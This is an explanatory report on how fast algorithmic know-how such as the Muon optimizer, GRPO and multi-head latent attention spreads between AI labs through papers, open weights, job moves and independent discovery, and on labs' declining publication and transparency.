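# Whether algorithmic know-how stays proprietary or spreads quickly between AI labs

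## What algorithmic know-how is and what makes it easy or hard to copy

Algorithmic know-how is the techniques, design choices and practical skill that make an AI model better, or cheaper to train or run. It does not include the chips, the raw data or the finished model. Diffusion is the spread of this know-how from one lab to others, for example through a published paper, a departing engineer, a conversation or close study of the product. The companies with the most to lose from diffusion are frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose best models are at or near the highest capability available.

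Observers disagree about how fast algorithmic know-how spreads. Some think methods reach rivals within months, so unusually good researchers give a lab only a brief lead, and a lasting lead comes from having the most chips. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, leans toward this view. It argues that know-how spills over in both directions between rich and poor labs, and that computing power matters most in determining which labs can compete at the frontier. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, likewise expects the cost of reproducing a capability to fall once someone has demonstrated it, partly because knowledge spreads.

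Others think labs guard the methods that matter. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models and found that some developers systematically get more out of the same amount of computation, though it attributes most of the best models' performance to scale. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how smaller developers catch up with the frontier, assumes for simplicity that better methods benefit everyone. The catch-up effect it describes would be weaker if leading firms kept their innovations to themselves.

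### How a lab makes a language model

A large language model is a program that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build one in stages. They first gather and clean an enormous amount of text. The next stage is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model works through billions or trillions of examples and the training software repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The number of calculations involved is called the compute of the training run. People also use "compute" to mean the chips that perform these calculations.

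Some pretraining know-how is in the optimizer, the rule that sets how much to change each weight. Almost everyone used AdamW for nearly a decade, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Jordan, Jin and colleagues then published an alternative in *Muon* (2024), which evens out each update before applying it so that a few strong directions of change don't overwhelm the rest.

Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge but few useful habits. Post-training then shapes its skills and behaviour. Developers show the model good answers to imitate, or they use reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the ones they don't. A simple piece of post-training know-how is to reward correct answers to problems that a computer can check, such as a sum or a program that must pass a test, so that no human has to grade each attempt. Labs use this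 kind of training to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before answering.

The last stage is inference, which means running the model for users. One well-known trick, speculative decoding, gets users their answers sooner. A small, fast model drafts several words ahead, and the large model checks the draft in one go and keeps the part it accepts.

A developer can keep a model's finished weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish them as an open-weight model that anyone can download. Even when the weights stay private, a rival can collect the model's answers and train another model on them. This process, called distillation, transfers some of the model's capability but not necessarily the methods that produced it.

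### What a method is worth

Researchers usually measure a method's value by how much compute it saves. Compute efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Effective compute is the actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods since a chosen baseline.

In tests reported in *Muon* (2025), models trained with Muon needed 48 to 52 percent as much compute to reach a given level of error as models trained with the baseline, AdamW. A lab with 100 units of compute that switches from AdamW to Muon therefore has about 200 units of effective compute. To match it, a competitor still using AdamW would need about 200 actual units, or twice as many chips for the same time.

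Estimates of Muon's gain range from about a tenth to a doubling, even though the method is public and anyone can test it. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needs 10 to 15 percent less training text to reach the same error, which would turn the 100 units into only 111 to 118. Jordan and colleagues' own estimate falls between that and a doubling, at more than 30 percent greater efficiency in the use of training examples.

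Some methods also give larger gains to labs with more compute. For example, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10<sup>15</sup> calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

The same essay's best guess is that, across the field, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. It suggests that better data accounts for most of this. That complicates the definition of know-how, because a method for filtering text is know-how but the filtered text is data. A lab that obtains the text gets much of the benefit without learning the method.

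### What makes know-how leak

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, defines algorithmic insights as the "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance, deployability or similar qualities. The definition covers both the idea and its working implementation, at every stage from pretraining to inference. It excludes chips, raw datasets and model weights. It also excludes public knowledge, unless a company has built that knowledge into its own implementation. The study matches security levels to different kinds of thief, but its list of properties is useful well beyond security.

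Four of these properties affect how easily an insight leaks. Size is how much information it contains, which affects whether a person can memorise it. Access is how many people need it to do their jobs. Medium is where it is stored, such as in source code, a design document, a slide for executives or somebody's memory. Observability is how much an outsider can infer from the product's behaviour. The other two affect how much the insight is worth to whoever gets it. Transferability is how well it works on other models and other hardware. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable, which depends on how soon something better replaces it and how soon another lab finds it independently.

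Muon is a good example of a small insight. Its central idea fits in a sentence, so someone could reveal it in a single remark. Anyone who sets up a training run has to know which optimizer it uses. A lab that wanted to hide Muon would have had almost no advantage except that outsiders would have little chance of identifying the optimizer by chatting with the finished model. The method also moves easily between models. Jordan and colleagues advise that a developer replacing a well-tuned AdamW should need to adjust only one setting. Muon could remain useful for a long time, given how long AdamW lasted, but a lab could have kept it secret only until somebody else thought of it.

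At the other extreme is a complete training pipeline, the software that feeds data to thousands of chips, coordinates them, recovers from their failures and saves the results. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention pipelines that take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement. That is too much to pass on in conversation, and outsiders can see almost none of it in the product. But many engineers must work on a pipeline, and it exists as code, as documentation and in their memories, so a thief can copy files, steal documents or coax an employee into talking. A stolen copy may still be of limited use, because such software often fits one company's chips and model designs, and a thief without comparable chips, data and engineers would struggle to run it at all.

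Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. The attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer, is among the most important ideas in the field, yet experts at their workshop thought an idea of that kind could leak through an overheard phone call.

Still, a one-sentence description may not be enough to make a method work. When researchers at the Chinese company Moonshot AI scaled Muon up, they had to add weight decay, a standard way of stopping weights from growing too large, and carefully adjust the size of the updates across the network. *MuonAll* (2025) describes these changes, which led to a model that Moonshot trained on 5.7 trillion tokens, or word fragments. A lab that knew only the central idea would have had to work out the changes itself.

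Moonshot wrote down its repairs, but much of what experienced engineers know is never written down. Others learn this tacit knowledge mainly by working alongside the people who have it. In an AI lab, it might be a sense of which small experiments will hold up at full scale, or of what to check when a run starts to go wrong. Such knowledge is hard to steal by copying files, but it is also hard for a lab to keep when the person who has it resigns. A company can protect a specific recipe as a trade secret if the recipe has value because others do not generally know it and the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that neither trade secret law nor non-disclosure agreements stop tacit expertise from moving when researchers change jobs.

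### Three delays

A statement such as "rivals are six months behind" can refer to the delay before rivals learn that a method exists, the further delay before they learn how it works, or the delay after that before they have a model that uses it.

A lab can become aware of a competitor's technique in a day. When OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, every competitor learned that the approach worked. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list the concept of reasoning models among the insights that outsiders easily notice. A training trick that leaves no trace in the product might go unnoticed for years.

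Working out the method takes longer, but often not much longer. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that several labs released reasoning models within months of o1. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. But these are famous successes, and nobody has counted the methods that rivals failed to reconstruct or never heard of. Reconstruction also costs money. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they have plenty left to work out after learning what they can from others.

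Even a lab that understood a rival's method perfectly on the day of release would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months under the essay's assumptions. The lab may also wait for its next big run, or for proof that the method is reliable. DeepSeek used Muon to pretrain its V4 model in 2026, more than a year after Jordan and colleagues had released the method publicly.

Two measures follow from this, and they can differ. The know-how lag is the time between one lab having a working method and another lab having it. The capability lag is the time between a leading model reaching a level of performance and a follower's model reaching it. Suppose a lab gets a method working in January, then finishes and releases a model built with it in July. A rival works out the method by November and has an equally good model in February. The know-how lag is ten months and the capability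 lag is seven. If the rival had instead bought twice as many chips or trained its model on the leader's answers (distillation), it might have caught up in capability without learning the method.

### How fast other industries leaked

Economists were measuring leaks of this kind long before AI labs existed. For *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), Edwin Mansfield gathered data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail what it was and how it worked within about a year. The two periods presumably start at different times, since a firm decides to develop a product before it has one.

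Firms that had information about a new product still needed time and money to copy it. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield reviews an earlier study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitators spent about 65 percent as much money as the innovator and took about 70 percent as long, measured from the start of their own research to the day their product went on sale. The time varied widely. For about half the products, the imitator took either less than 40 percent of the innovator's time or longer than the innovator.

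For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing. The reason was often what Mansfield also calls know-how, technical information that comes from highly specialised experience and that patents do not disclose. The firms quickest to adopt other people's technology tended to spend heavily on their own research. The experiment budgets of MiniMax and Zhipu AI fit this pattern, since a lab has to be able to do research to copy another lab's.

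Important new techniques took even longer to spread through whole industries. All the major American firms in coal, steel, railways and brewing generally took more than ten years to begin using one. But those techniques often required new plant and equipment, whereas a lab can adopt a new optimizer with a few lines of code and a training run it was going to do anyway.

A year's head start is also a bigger advantage where methods improve faster. If methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, a lab *m* months behind in know-how needs *g*<sup>*m*/12</sup> times the leader's compute to match it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a historical rate of about threefold a year. At that rate, a lab needs 1.7 times the leader's compute if it is six months behind and three times if it is a year behind. At Epoch AI's guess of tenfold a year, it needs 3.2 times and ten times as much. These are upper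 limits for a given rate, because they assume that the leader keeps every improvement to itself, and much of the progress behind both estimates came from published methods.

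## Published research, and what labs have stopped publishing

Once a lab publishes a paper, all its rivals can read it immediately at almost no cost. In the 2010s, big technology companies let their researchers publish even their best ideas. The leading labs now hold back much more. How much that slows their rivals depends on what the rivals had been learning from papers.

### What a rival gets from a paper

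A good machine learning paper contains an idea and evidence that it works at a stated scale. The evidence can be more useful than the idea, because labs have more ideas than they can afford to test, and a rival that reads about a successful large run knows where to use its own compute. Many papers also list the hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training starts, such as the number of layers in the network. Finding good settings takes many trial runs, so a published list saves other labs money. Some authors also release their code.

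In *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, Google researchers described the design in full and listed their settings. They reported that their larger model had trained for three and a half days on eight chips, and they put the code online.

Papers rarely describe failed experiments, though a list of them could save a rival lab months of work. They also tend to be vague about data. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) points out that when a developer names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a source, it hasn't explained which pages it kept or what it did to them. Few papers cover the engineering that keeps thousands of chips working together.

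### How the transformer and GPT-3 spread

Google researchers presented the transformer in June 2017 as a better way to translate text. A year later OpenAI published its first GPT model, which used the same design. Google also built transformer models, but it was late to capitalise on the breakthrough, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made the technology famous, in November 2022.

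OpenAI's GPT-3 paper of May 2020 described a model much like its predecessor in design but over a hundred times larger, and showed how much the extra size had improved it. OpenAI published the architecture and the main settings but did not release the weights, the training code or the dataset.

In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 set of case studies for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier examined GPT-3 and eight similar models. He counted a model as a replication if its developer trained it from scratch with the same architecture and came within 2 percent of the original's benchmark results. By that standard, the first replication of GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, published in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. The only other group known to be trying was EleutherAI, an independent research collective, which could not get enough chips and stopped at a much smaller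 model. DeepMind, however, had trained Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, within seven months of the GPT-3 paper, but did not announce it for another year.

The 23 months between OpenAI's paper and Meta's are a poor measure of how hard GPT-3 was to copy. Meta's project took only 78 days from its start to a trained model, and Meta published about four months after that, so the project must have begun well over a year after OpenAI's paper came out. Most labs that could have copied GPT-3 preferred to build something different or better.

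Cottier concluded that the main obstacle for developers that did want a model like GPT-3 was the cost of compute, followed by finding people who had trained models of that size. Most of the ideas were public, so a lack of them was not a serious obstacle. Cottier estimated the total compute cost, including experiments, at about $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for Meta's OPT-175B. Better chips explain a large part of the difference, and Meta could also draw on two more years of published research and free software.

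DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data but, in Cottier's view, lacked the conviction that such a large model would be so useful. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, told Cottier that DeepMind had already begun scaling up its language models but that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". Cottier's best guess was that GPT-3's release brought the work at both labs forward by six months, with a 90 percent range of one to 18 months.

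Cottier estimated that publishing a full list of a model's settings saves a replicator 8 percent of total compute cost, with a range of 1 to 20 percent. For GPT-3, that came to about $440,000. EleutherAI based its settings on GPT-3's because it could not afford to search for its own, and Cottier guessed that this saved about two weeks.

The unpublished code mattered more, at least to EleutherAI. Cottier thought that having OpenAI's code would have let EleutherAI finish two months sooner but would have saved Meta only two weeks, because Meta had more engineers and they were more experienced. All these figures are one researcher's judgement about a handful of projects, but the comparison suggests that withholding code harms a lab's weakest competitors more than the ones it worries about.

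Other developers also filled in much of what OpenAI had left out. The chipmaker Nvidia released Megatron-LM, software for training a large model across many chips, and Meta and EleutherAI built on it. EleutherAI assembled an open dataset called the Pile, and Meta used part of it for OPT-175B. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, in which each published tool, dataset or smaller model makes an unpublished model easier to reproduce. A lab that withholds its own work does little to stop a cascade if everyone else keeps publishing.

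### How labs came to publish less

Cottier was 70 percent confident in 2022 that the three leading developers, then OpenAI, Google and DeepMind, would become more closed. OpenAI did so within months. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method, citing competition and safety. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the whole series, finds that OpenAI has become less transparent in some respects as its products have grown more sophisticated.

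The GPT-4 report was still useful to rivals because it disclosed that OpenAI had predicted parts of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It showed them that such predictions were possible but didn't explain how to make them.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They described stricter internal vetting and more bureaucracy, meant to protect the company's edge. Some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* recounts that one researcher could not imagine the lab releasing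 the transformer paper today.

According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind refused to release some papers that contained sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of models, and some in which Gemini compared badly with competitors. The lab also blocked some work on the weaknesses of other companies' systems, to avoid looking hostile. Only the first restriction protects know-how. The other two protect Google's reputation and its relations with other companies, so a count of blocked papers would overstate how much know-how DeepMind is hiding.

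DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive at the time, was blunter in January 2026. He told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that commercial pressure meant labs could no longer share some things as openly, which he called "a shame" but understandable.

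Meta had emphasized openness but published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* mentions this alongside Google's long delay in documenting Gemini 2.5, which British lawmakers criticized.

### What labs still disclose

The most thorough attempt to measure disclosure is an index that researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses, averaged 78. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 36, while Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15.

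The drop from 58 exaggerates the change, because the researchers replaced or rewrote all but nine of the indicators and made several of them stricter. But some companies did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

The total score is also a rough guide to how much know-how is disclosed, since a company can earn points for describing its water use or its policy on whistleblowers. A rival would care more about the indicators for architecture, data and training methods. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, reports that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes its size and design. Companies also scored poorly on disclosing where their training data came from and what was in it.

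Only three of the index's indicators cover training methods. A company earns the first by naming the stages of training, the second by explaining the objective of each stage, and the third by releasing its code. A company can easily earn the first two without teaching a competitor much. Islam and Zaman applied 24 of the index's indicators to the pretraining of 41 models with downloadable weights. Developers' documents named the stages for all 41 models and explained the objectives for 37. But for 27 of the models, developers had released little besides the weights, and none of those 27 came with training code that met the standard.

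Many developers also don't fully disclose how they prepare their data. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests of language models for the German public sector, includes grades for the documentation of 39 models. The average score was 97 percent for architecture but 48 percent for training and data, and only seven models had a full account of how the developer had selected and cleaned the data. If Epoch AI is right that better data accounts for most of the field's gains in efficiency, the documentation for the other 32 omits some of the information a rival would most want.

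Islam and Zaman also compared how much developers disclosed about pretraining from one release to the next. Scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's fell from 6 points out of 24 to 3 over several releases. DeepSeek may still be publishing its methods, because Islam and Zaman left out post-training and used no indicator for architecture. A lab could publish a new network design and a complete recipe for training a reasoning model without gaining a point. Technical reports for open-weight models often contain such details.

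*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and found that the share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. Companies may be publishing elsewhere, as *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) suggests that they increasingly use their own channels. The industry papers that still appear at conferences are better documented than academic ones, possibly because companies release code and data once these no longer give them an advantage. If so, rivals would mostly be learning about less valuable methods from these papers.

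Labs remain fairly open about what their models can do. Wan and colleagues found that most companies publish tests of their models' capabilities and risks, though often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Rivals can therefore usually see what they have to match, except when a lab uses a model only internally. Outsiders know especially little about those models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

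### Why labs publish at all

Labs probably publish mainly to recruit researchers, who build their reputations on work that others can read, check and cite. Many prefer an employer that lets them publish. Technical detail also makes a lab's results more credible, which helps to attract investors and customers as well as staff. Some companies profit directly when others adopt their methods. Nvidia gave away its Megatron-LM training software, but not the model it had trained with that software, and people who use Megatron-LM to train large models need a lot of chips, which Nvidia sells.

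Restricting publication can make a lab less attractive to researchers. One DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that a ban on publishing was "a career killer", and ITdaily reports that some people left because of the restrictions. According to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), the lab's record in hiring and keeping researchers worsened over the period when it tightened its rules, and the data company Zeki suggests that the rules may have weakened one of its main attractions.

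The timing fits, but other explanations do too. Current and former employees told Nolan about rivals' cash offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. Some researchers also disliked the lab's turn from open-ended science to products. Many of those who left went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, and a researcher who mainly wanted the freedom to publish would be unlikely to choose OpenAI, which earned no points for describing its own model.

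Secrecy probably hurts a lab most when its researchers can leave for somewhere that publishes more. As more labs cut back on publishing, researchers have fewer such places to go, so each lab risks less by doing the same. But some researchers, who may include some of the best, can still start a company or return to a university. If they leave, they also take what they remember of the unpublished work with them.

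### What a six-month embargo can achieve

An embargo on a paper does little once a rival has learned the method another way, such as by hiring someone who knows it or working it out independently. Employees of leading labs often told Albergotti that people change jobs so quickly that companies might as well publish their research. Hassabis thinks the retreat from open research has slowed the field. Job changes could keep the richest labs informed, however, while universities and small companies that cannot hire those people fall behind.

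Independent discovery can be quick too. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 and its earlier work on scaling, another developer would have reached the same results in about six months, with a range of one to 18 months. On that guess, if OpenAI had held GPT-3 back for six months, there was roughly an even chance that another developer would have matched it before the embargo ended.

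Suppose, though, that a rival can learn a method only from the paper, which a lab has ready in March. If the lab publishes immediately, the rival spends two months testing the method and three months training a model with it, and has the model in August. A six-month embargo delays that model until the following February. If the method halves the compute needed, as in the best results for Muon, the lab has the equivalent of twice as many chips for an extra six months, long enough to train another model or two. This is a real advantage, but it comes from one method, and the rival may have embargoed discoveries of its own.

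The six-month wait in DeepMind's 2025 policy is also not much longer than some labs were already waiting. Cottier roughly estimates that OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper four months later than it could have, and that DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine. Both labs seem to have waited partly because they were concerned about spreading a powerful model. Labs had previously decided on such delays case by case, and DeepMind's policy made them a rule for papers like these.

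An embargo works best for an improvement that a lab can use immediately in its next model and that will soon be superseded. It does much less to protect an idea that stays useful for years. If Google had held back the transformer for six months, the paper would have appeared in December 2017. OpenAI's first GPT might have slipped to the end of 2018, and Google would still have had almost four years to build something like ChatGPT before OpenAI did. To keep the transformer to itself, Google would have had to recognise in 2017 that a paper about translation was worth keeping secret, refuse to publish it at all, and hope that nobody else thought of the idea.

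## What open-weight models reveal

A developer that releases a model's weights has to release the model's design too, because nobody can run the model without knowing how to use the weights in its calculations. Rivals therefore learn the design the day the weights come out. They learn how the developer trained the model only if the developer explains it, usually in a technical report.

### What a download contains

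A typical download contains the weights in named tables, a settings file, and a tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. The names and sizes of the tables show how the model is structured.

*Kimi K3*, the download page for a July 2026 model from Moonshot AI, lists the model's main features. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights in 93 layers and a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens. Sixty-nine layers use one attention design and 24 use another. All but one of the layers contain 896 "experts", small sub-networks from which the model selects 16 for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, lets a developer enlarge a model without using all of it for every token. K3 uses 104 billion of its weights per token.

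Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the release of its weights for 27 July, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). Between those dates, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* noted that Moonshot had not disclosed how many weights K3 used per token. After Moonshot published its report on K3, a programmer used it to rebuild the architecture in a public code repository, also titled *Kimi K3*. The rebuilt design has 2.778 trillion weights, which rounds to the 2.78 trillion in Moonshot's report. But the repository runs only small models and leaves out large-scale training.

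A rival can't tell from a model's weights what mixture of data the developer used, in what order, which problems it set during reinforcement learning, or which designs it tried and abandoned. This information can matter more than the model's design. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that it used no new algorithm in post-training and that all the substantive changes were in the data, including many more automatically generated tasks. A rival that downloads the weights doesn't get those tasks.

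### What the technical report adds

A good technical report explains why the developer chose the design. The weights of Moonshot's earlier model, K2, show that it has 384 experts and uses eight at a time, a ratio of 48 to one. The technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes the experiments behind that choice. Moonshot trained small models with the same number of active experts but different totals. To reach the same error as a model with a ratio of 48, a model with a ratio of eight needed 1.69 times as much compute, and one with a ratio of 32 needed 1.15 times as much. A rival can learn from this that adding experts helps, but with diminishing returns.

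Reports can also disclose the order of training. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI (now also called Z.ai), describes a first stage of 27 trillion tokens that favoured code and reasoning early on. Zhipu AI then extended the text length the model could handle from about 4,000 tokens to 200,000. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to train the model on reasoning problems, then on tasks that take many steps and tools, and then on general behaviour.

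Zhipu AI even described some experiments that went badly. It tried to reduce the computation that attention needs in a model with nine billion weights by restricting half the layers to nearby text. When it restricted every other layer, the model's score on a test with very long documents fell from 75 to 45, even after further training. When it searched for the best layers to restrict, the score fell only to 70. Other labs can now skip the first experiment. But a company chooses which failures to publish, and these support the design Zhipu AI ended up with.

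Moonshot says only that K2's 15.5 trillion training tokens came from web text, code, mathematics and "knowledge", without giving the proportions. It does explain one technique, using a language model to rewrite good text in different styles. An early version of K2 answered 23.8 percent of questions correctly on a factual quiz after training ten times on the same text, and 28.9 percent after training once on each of ten rewrites. A rival can apply this technique to its own text without seeing Moonshot's.

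### How multi-head latent attention works

Of DeepSeek's two best-known methods, only multi-head latent attention (MLA) is visible to anyone who downloads the model, because it is part of the architecture. The other, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is a training method that rivals know about because DeepSeek described it.

MLA saves memory when a model reads or writes long texts. For every token, each attention layer computes a key, which is used to find the token later, and a value, which holds the information to retrieve. The layer also computes a query for each new token, compares it with the earlier keys, and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with every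 token and can fill a chip's memory.

Developers had usually shrunk the cache with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that MLA instead compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one short list of numbers, the latent vector, and stores only that. Other parts of the layer in effect expand the vector again for each head. The compression is a table of weights trained with the rest of the model, so training determines which information the vector keeps.

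In DeepSeek's version, the cache holds 512 compressed numbers per layer for each token, plus 64 that help record the token's position. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and each number takes two bytes, so a token needs 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes, or about 70 kilobytes. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses grouped-query attention, needs 516 kilobytes per token. A text of 100,000 tokens therefore takes about 7 gigabytes in DeepSeek-V3 and about 52 in Llama. Part of the difference comes from the shapes of the two models. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) estimates that MLA itself reduces the memory needed by a factor of roughly five.

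### How group relative policy optimization works

In reinforcement learning, the training software should reinforce a correct answer more strongly when the problem is hard than when it is easy, so it needs something to compare each score with. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, the value model, to predict how well the first will do. The value model is typically as large as the model being trained, so it requires a lot of extra computation.

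GRPO needs no value model. DeepSeek's researchers introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to do mathematics. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the software compares each answer's score with the average for the group. *Every Step Counts* (2026) gives the formula for an answer's advantage, which determines how strongly the software encourages or discourages it:

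advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If the model answers a hard arithmetic question four times and only the first answer is right, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The software then adjusts the weights to make every token of the first answer more likely and every token of the others less likely, with a limit on how far each adjustment can go. If three of the four answers had been right, each right one would have had an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one −1.73.

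According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO cuts the number of models in memory from three to two, the model being trained and a fixed reference copy. In exchange, developers often generate many more answers to each question. If all the answers get the same score, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. A lab therefore needs a large supply of questions that its model gets right only some of the time. DeepSeek published the formula for GRPO, but a rival still has to find or build those questions itself.

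### How DeepSeek's designs spread

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) in DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024 and used it again in DeepSeek-V3 that December. Moonshot adopted it for K2 in July 2025. Moonshot's report compares K2 with DeepSeek-V3, and the two have much in common, including the number of layers. But K2 has 384 experts instead of 256, and 64 attention heads instead of 128. Moonshot had found that doubling the number of heads reduced the error by only 0.5 to 1.2 percent, while increasing the computation needed to run the model by 83 percent with a context of 128,000 tokens.

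Zhipu AI adopted MLA for GLM-5 in February 2026. In its first tests, MLA scored 33.5 on a set of programming problems, against 38.5 for the older grouped-query attention. Zhipu AI was training with Muon, which works on a whole table of weights at a time, and some of MLA's tables combine the weights for many heads. Its engineers split those tables so that Muon treated each head separately. The programming score rose to 36.7, and MLA was roughly level with grouped-query attention across four tests. MLA and Muon were both public, but Zhipu AI had to do its own research to make them work well together.

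A later DeepSeek design spread faster. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, released in September 2025, uses a small component called an indexer to pick out the earlier tokens that matter most, so the model can skip the rest. Zhipu AI's GLM-5 included it five months later. DeepSeek had adapted its own model with 943.7 billion tokens of extra training, but Zhipu AI found that 20 billion were enough. The Korean company SK Telecom also used DeepSeek's indexer, according to its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (August 2026). Its model uses only 2,048 earlier positions for each token, even in a text of 128,000 tokens.

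By then DeepSeek had newer designs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), published in June, describes a form of attention that also merges the stored entries of neighbouring tokens. For a text of a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs a tenth of the cache that DeepSeek-V3.2 did. V4.1-Flash, released in September, cut the cache to about a quarter of its predecessor's. Even when labs keep nothing secret, a lab that copies published designs can end up a generation behind one that keeps inventing them.

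GRPO's path is harder to trace because outsiders can't check for it in the weights. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes its use in DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek then used it in R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025 in response to OpenAI's o1. Guo, Yang and colleagues published the R1 work in *Nature* that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). DeepSeek was still using GRPO for V4 in 2026.

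Other researchers have since examined and modified GRPO. *OR Else* (2026) reports that one group found a bias in it that can reward longer answers, and proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO. The paper itself tests a replacement for another part of the method. DeepSeek benefits from this research without funding it.

### Muon's path into large models

Jordan and colleagues described the Muon optimizer in a blog post in late 2024. Moonshot published its tests of the method in February 2025, along with the changes it had needed to train a larger model. Five months later it used Muon to train K2, which has about a trillion weights.

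Muon caused a new problem at that scale. In a trial with 53 billion weights, the scores that measure how strongly a query matches a key rose above 1,000, a level that often makes training unstable. Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, checks each attention head after every update and shrinks its query and key weights if its highest score exceeds 100. If the highest score is 400, for example, QK-Clip halves both sets of weights, which brings the score down to 100. With QK-Clip, Moonshot trained K2 on all 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in error.

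Zhipu AI used Muon for GLM-4.5 in 2025. For GLM-5, it switched to applying Muon to each attention head separately and found that training stayed stable without clipping. DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4 in June 2026, crediting Moonshot as well as Jordan and colleagues. In July, Moonshot's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), described "Per-Head Muon", which also optimizes heads independently. DeepSeek used a similar method in V4.1-Flash in September.

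| Method | First public description | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024; Kimi K2, July 2025; GLM-5, February 2026; 24 layers of Kimi K3, July 2026 |
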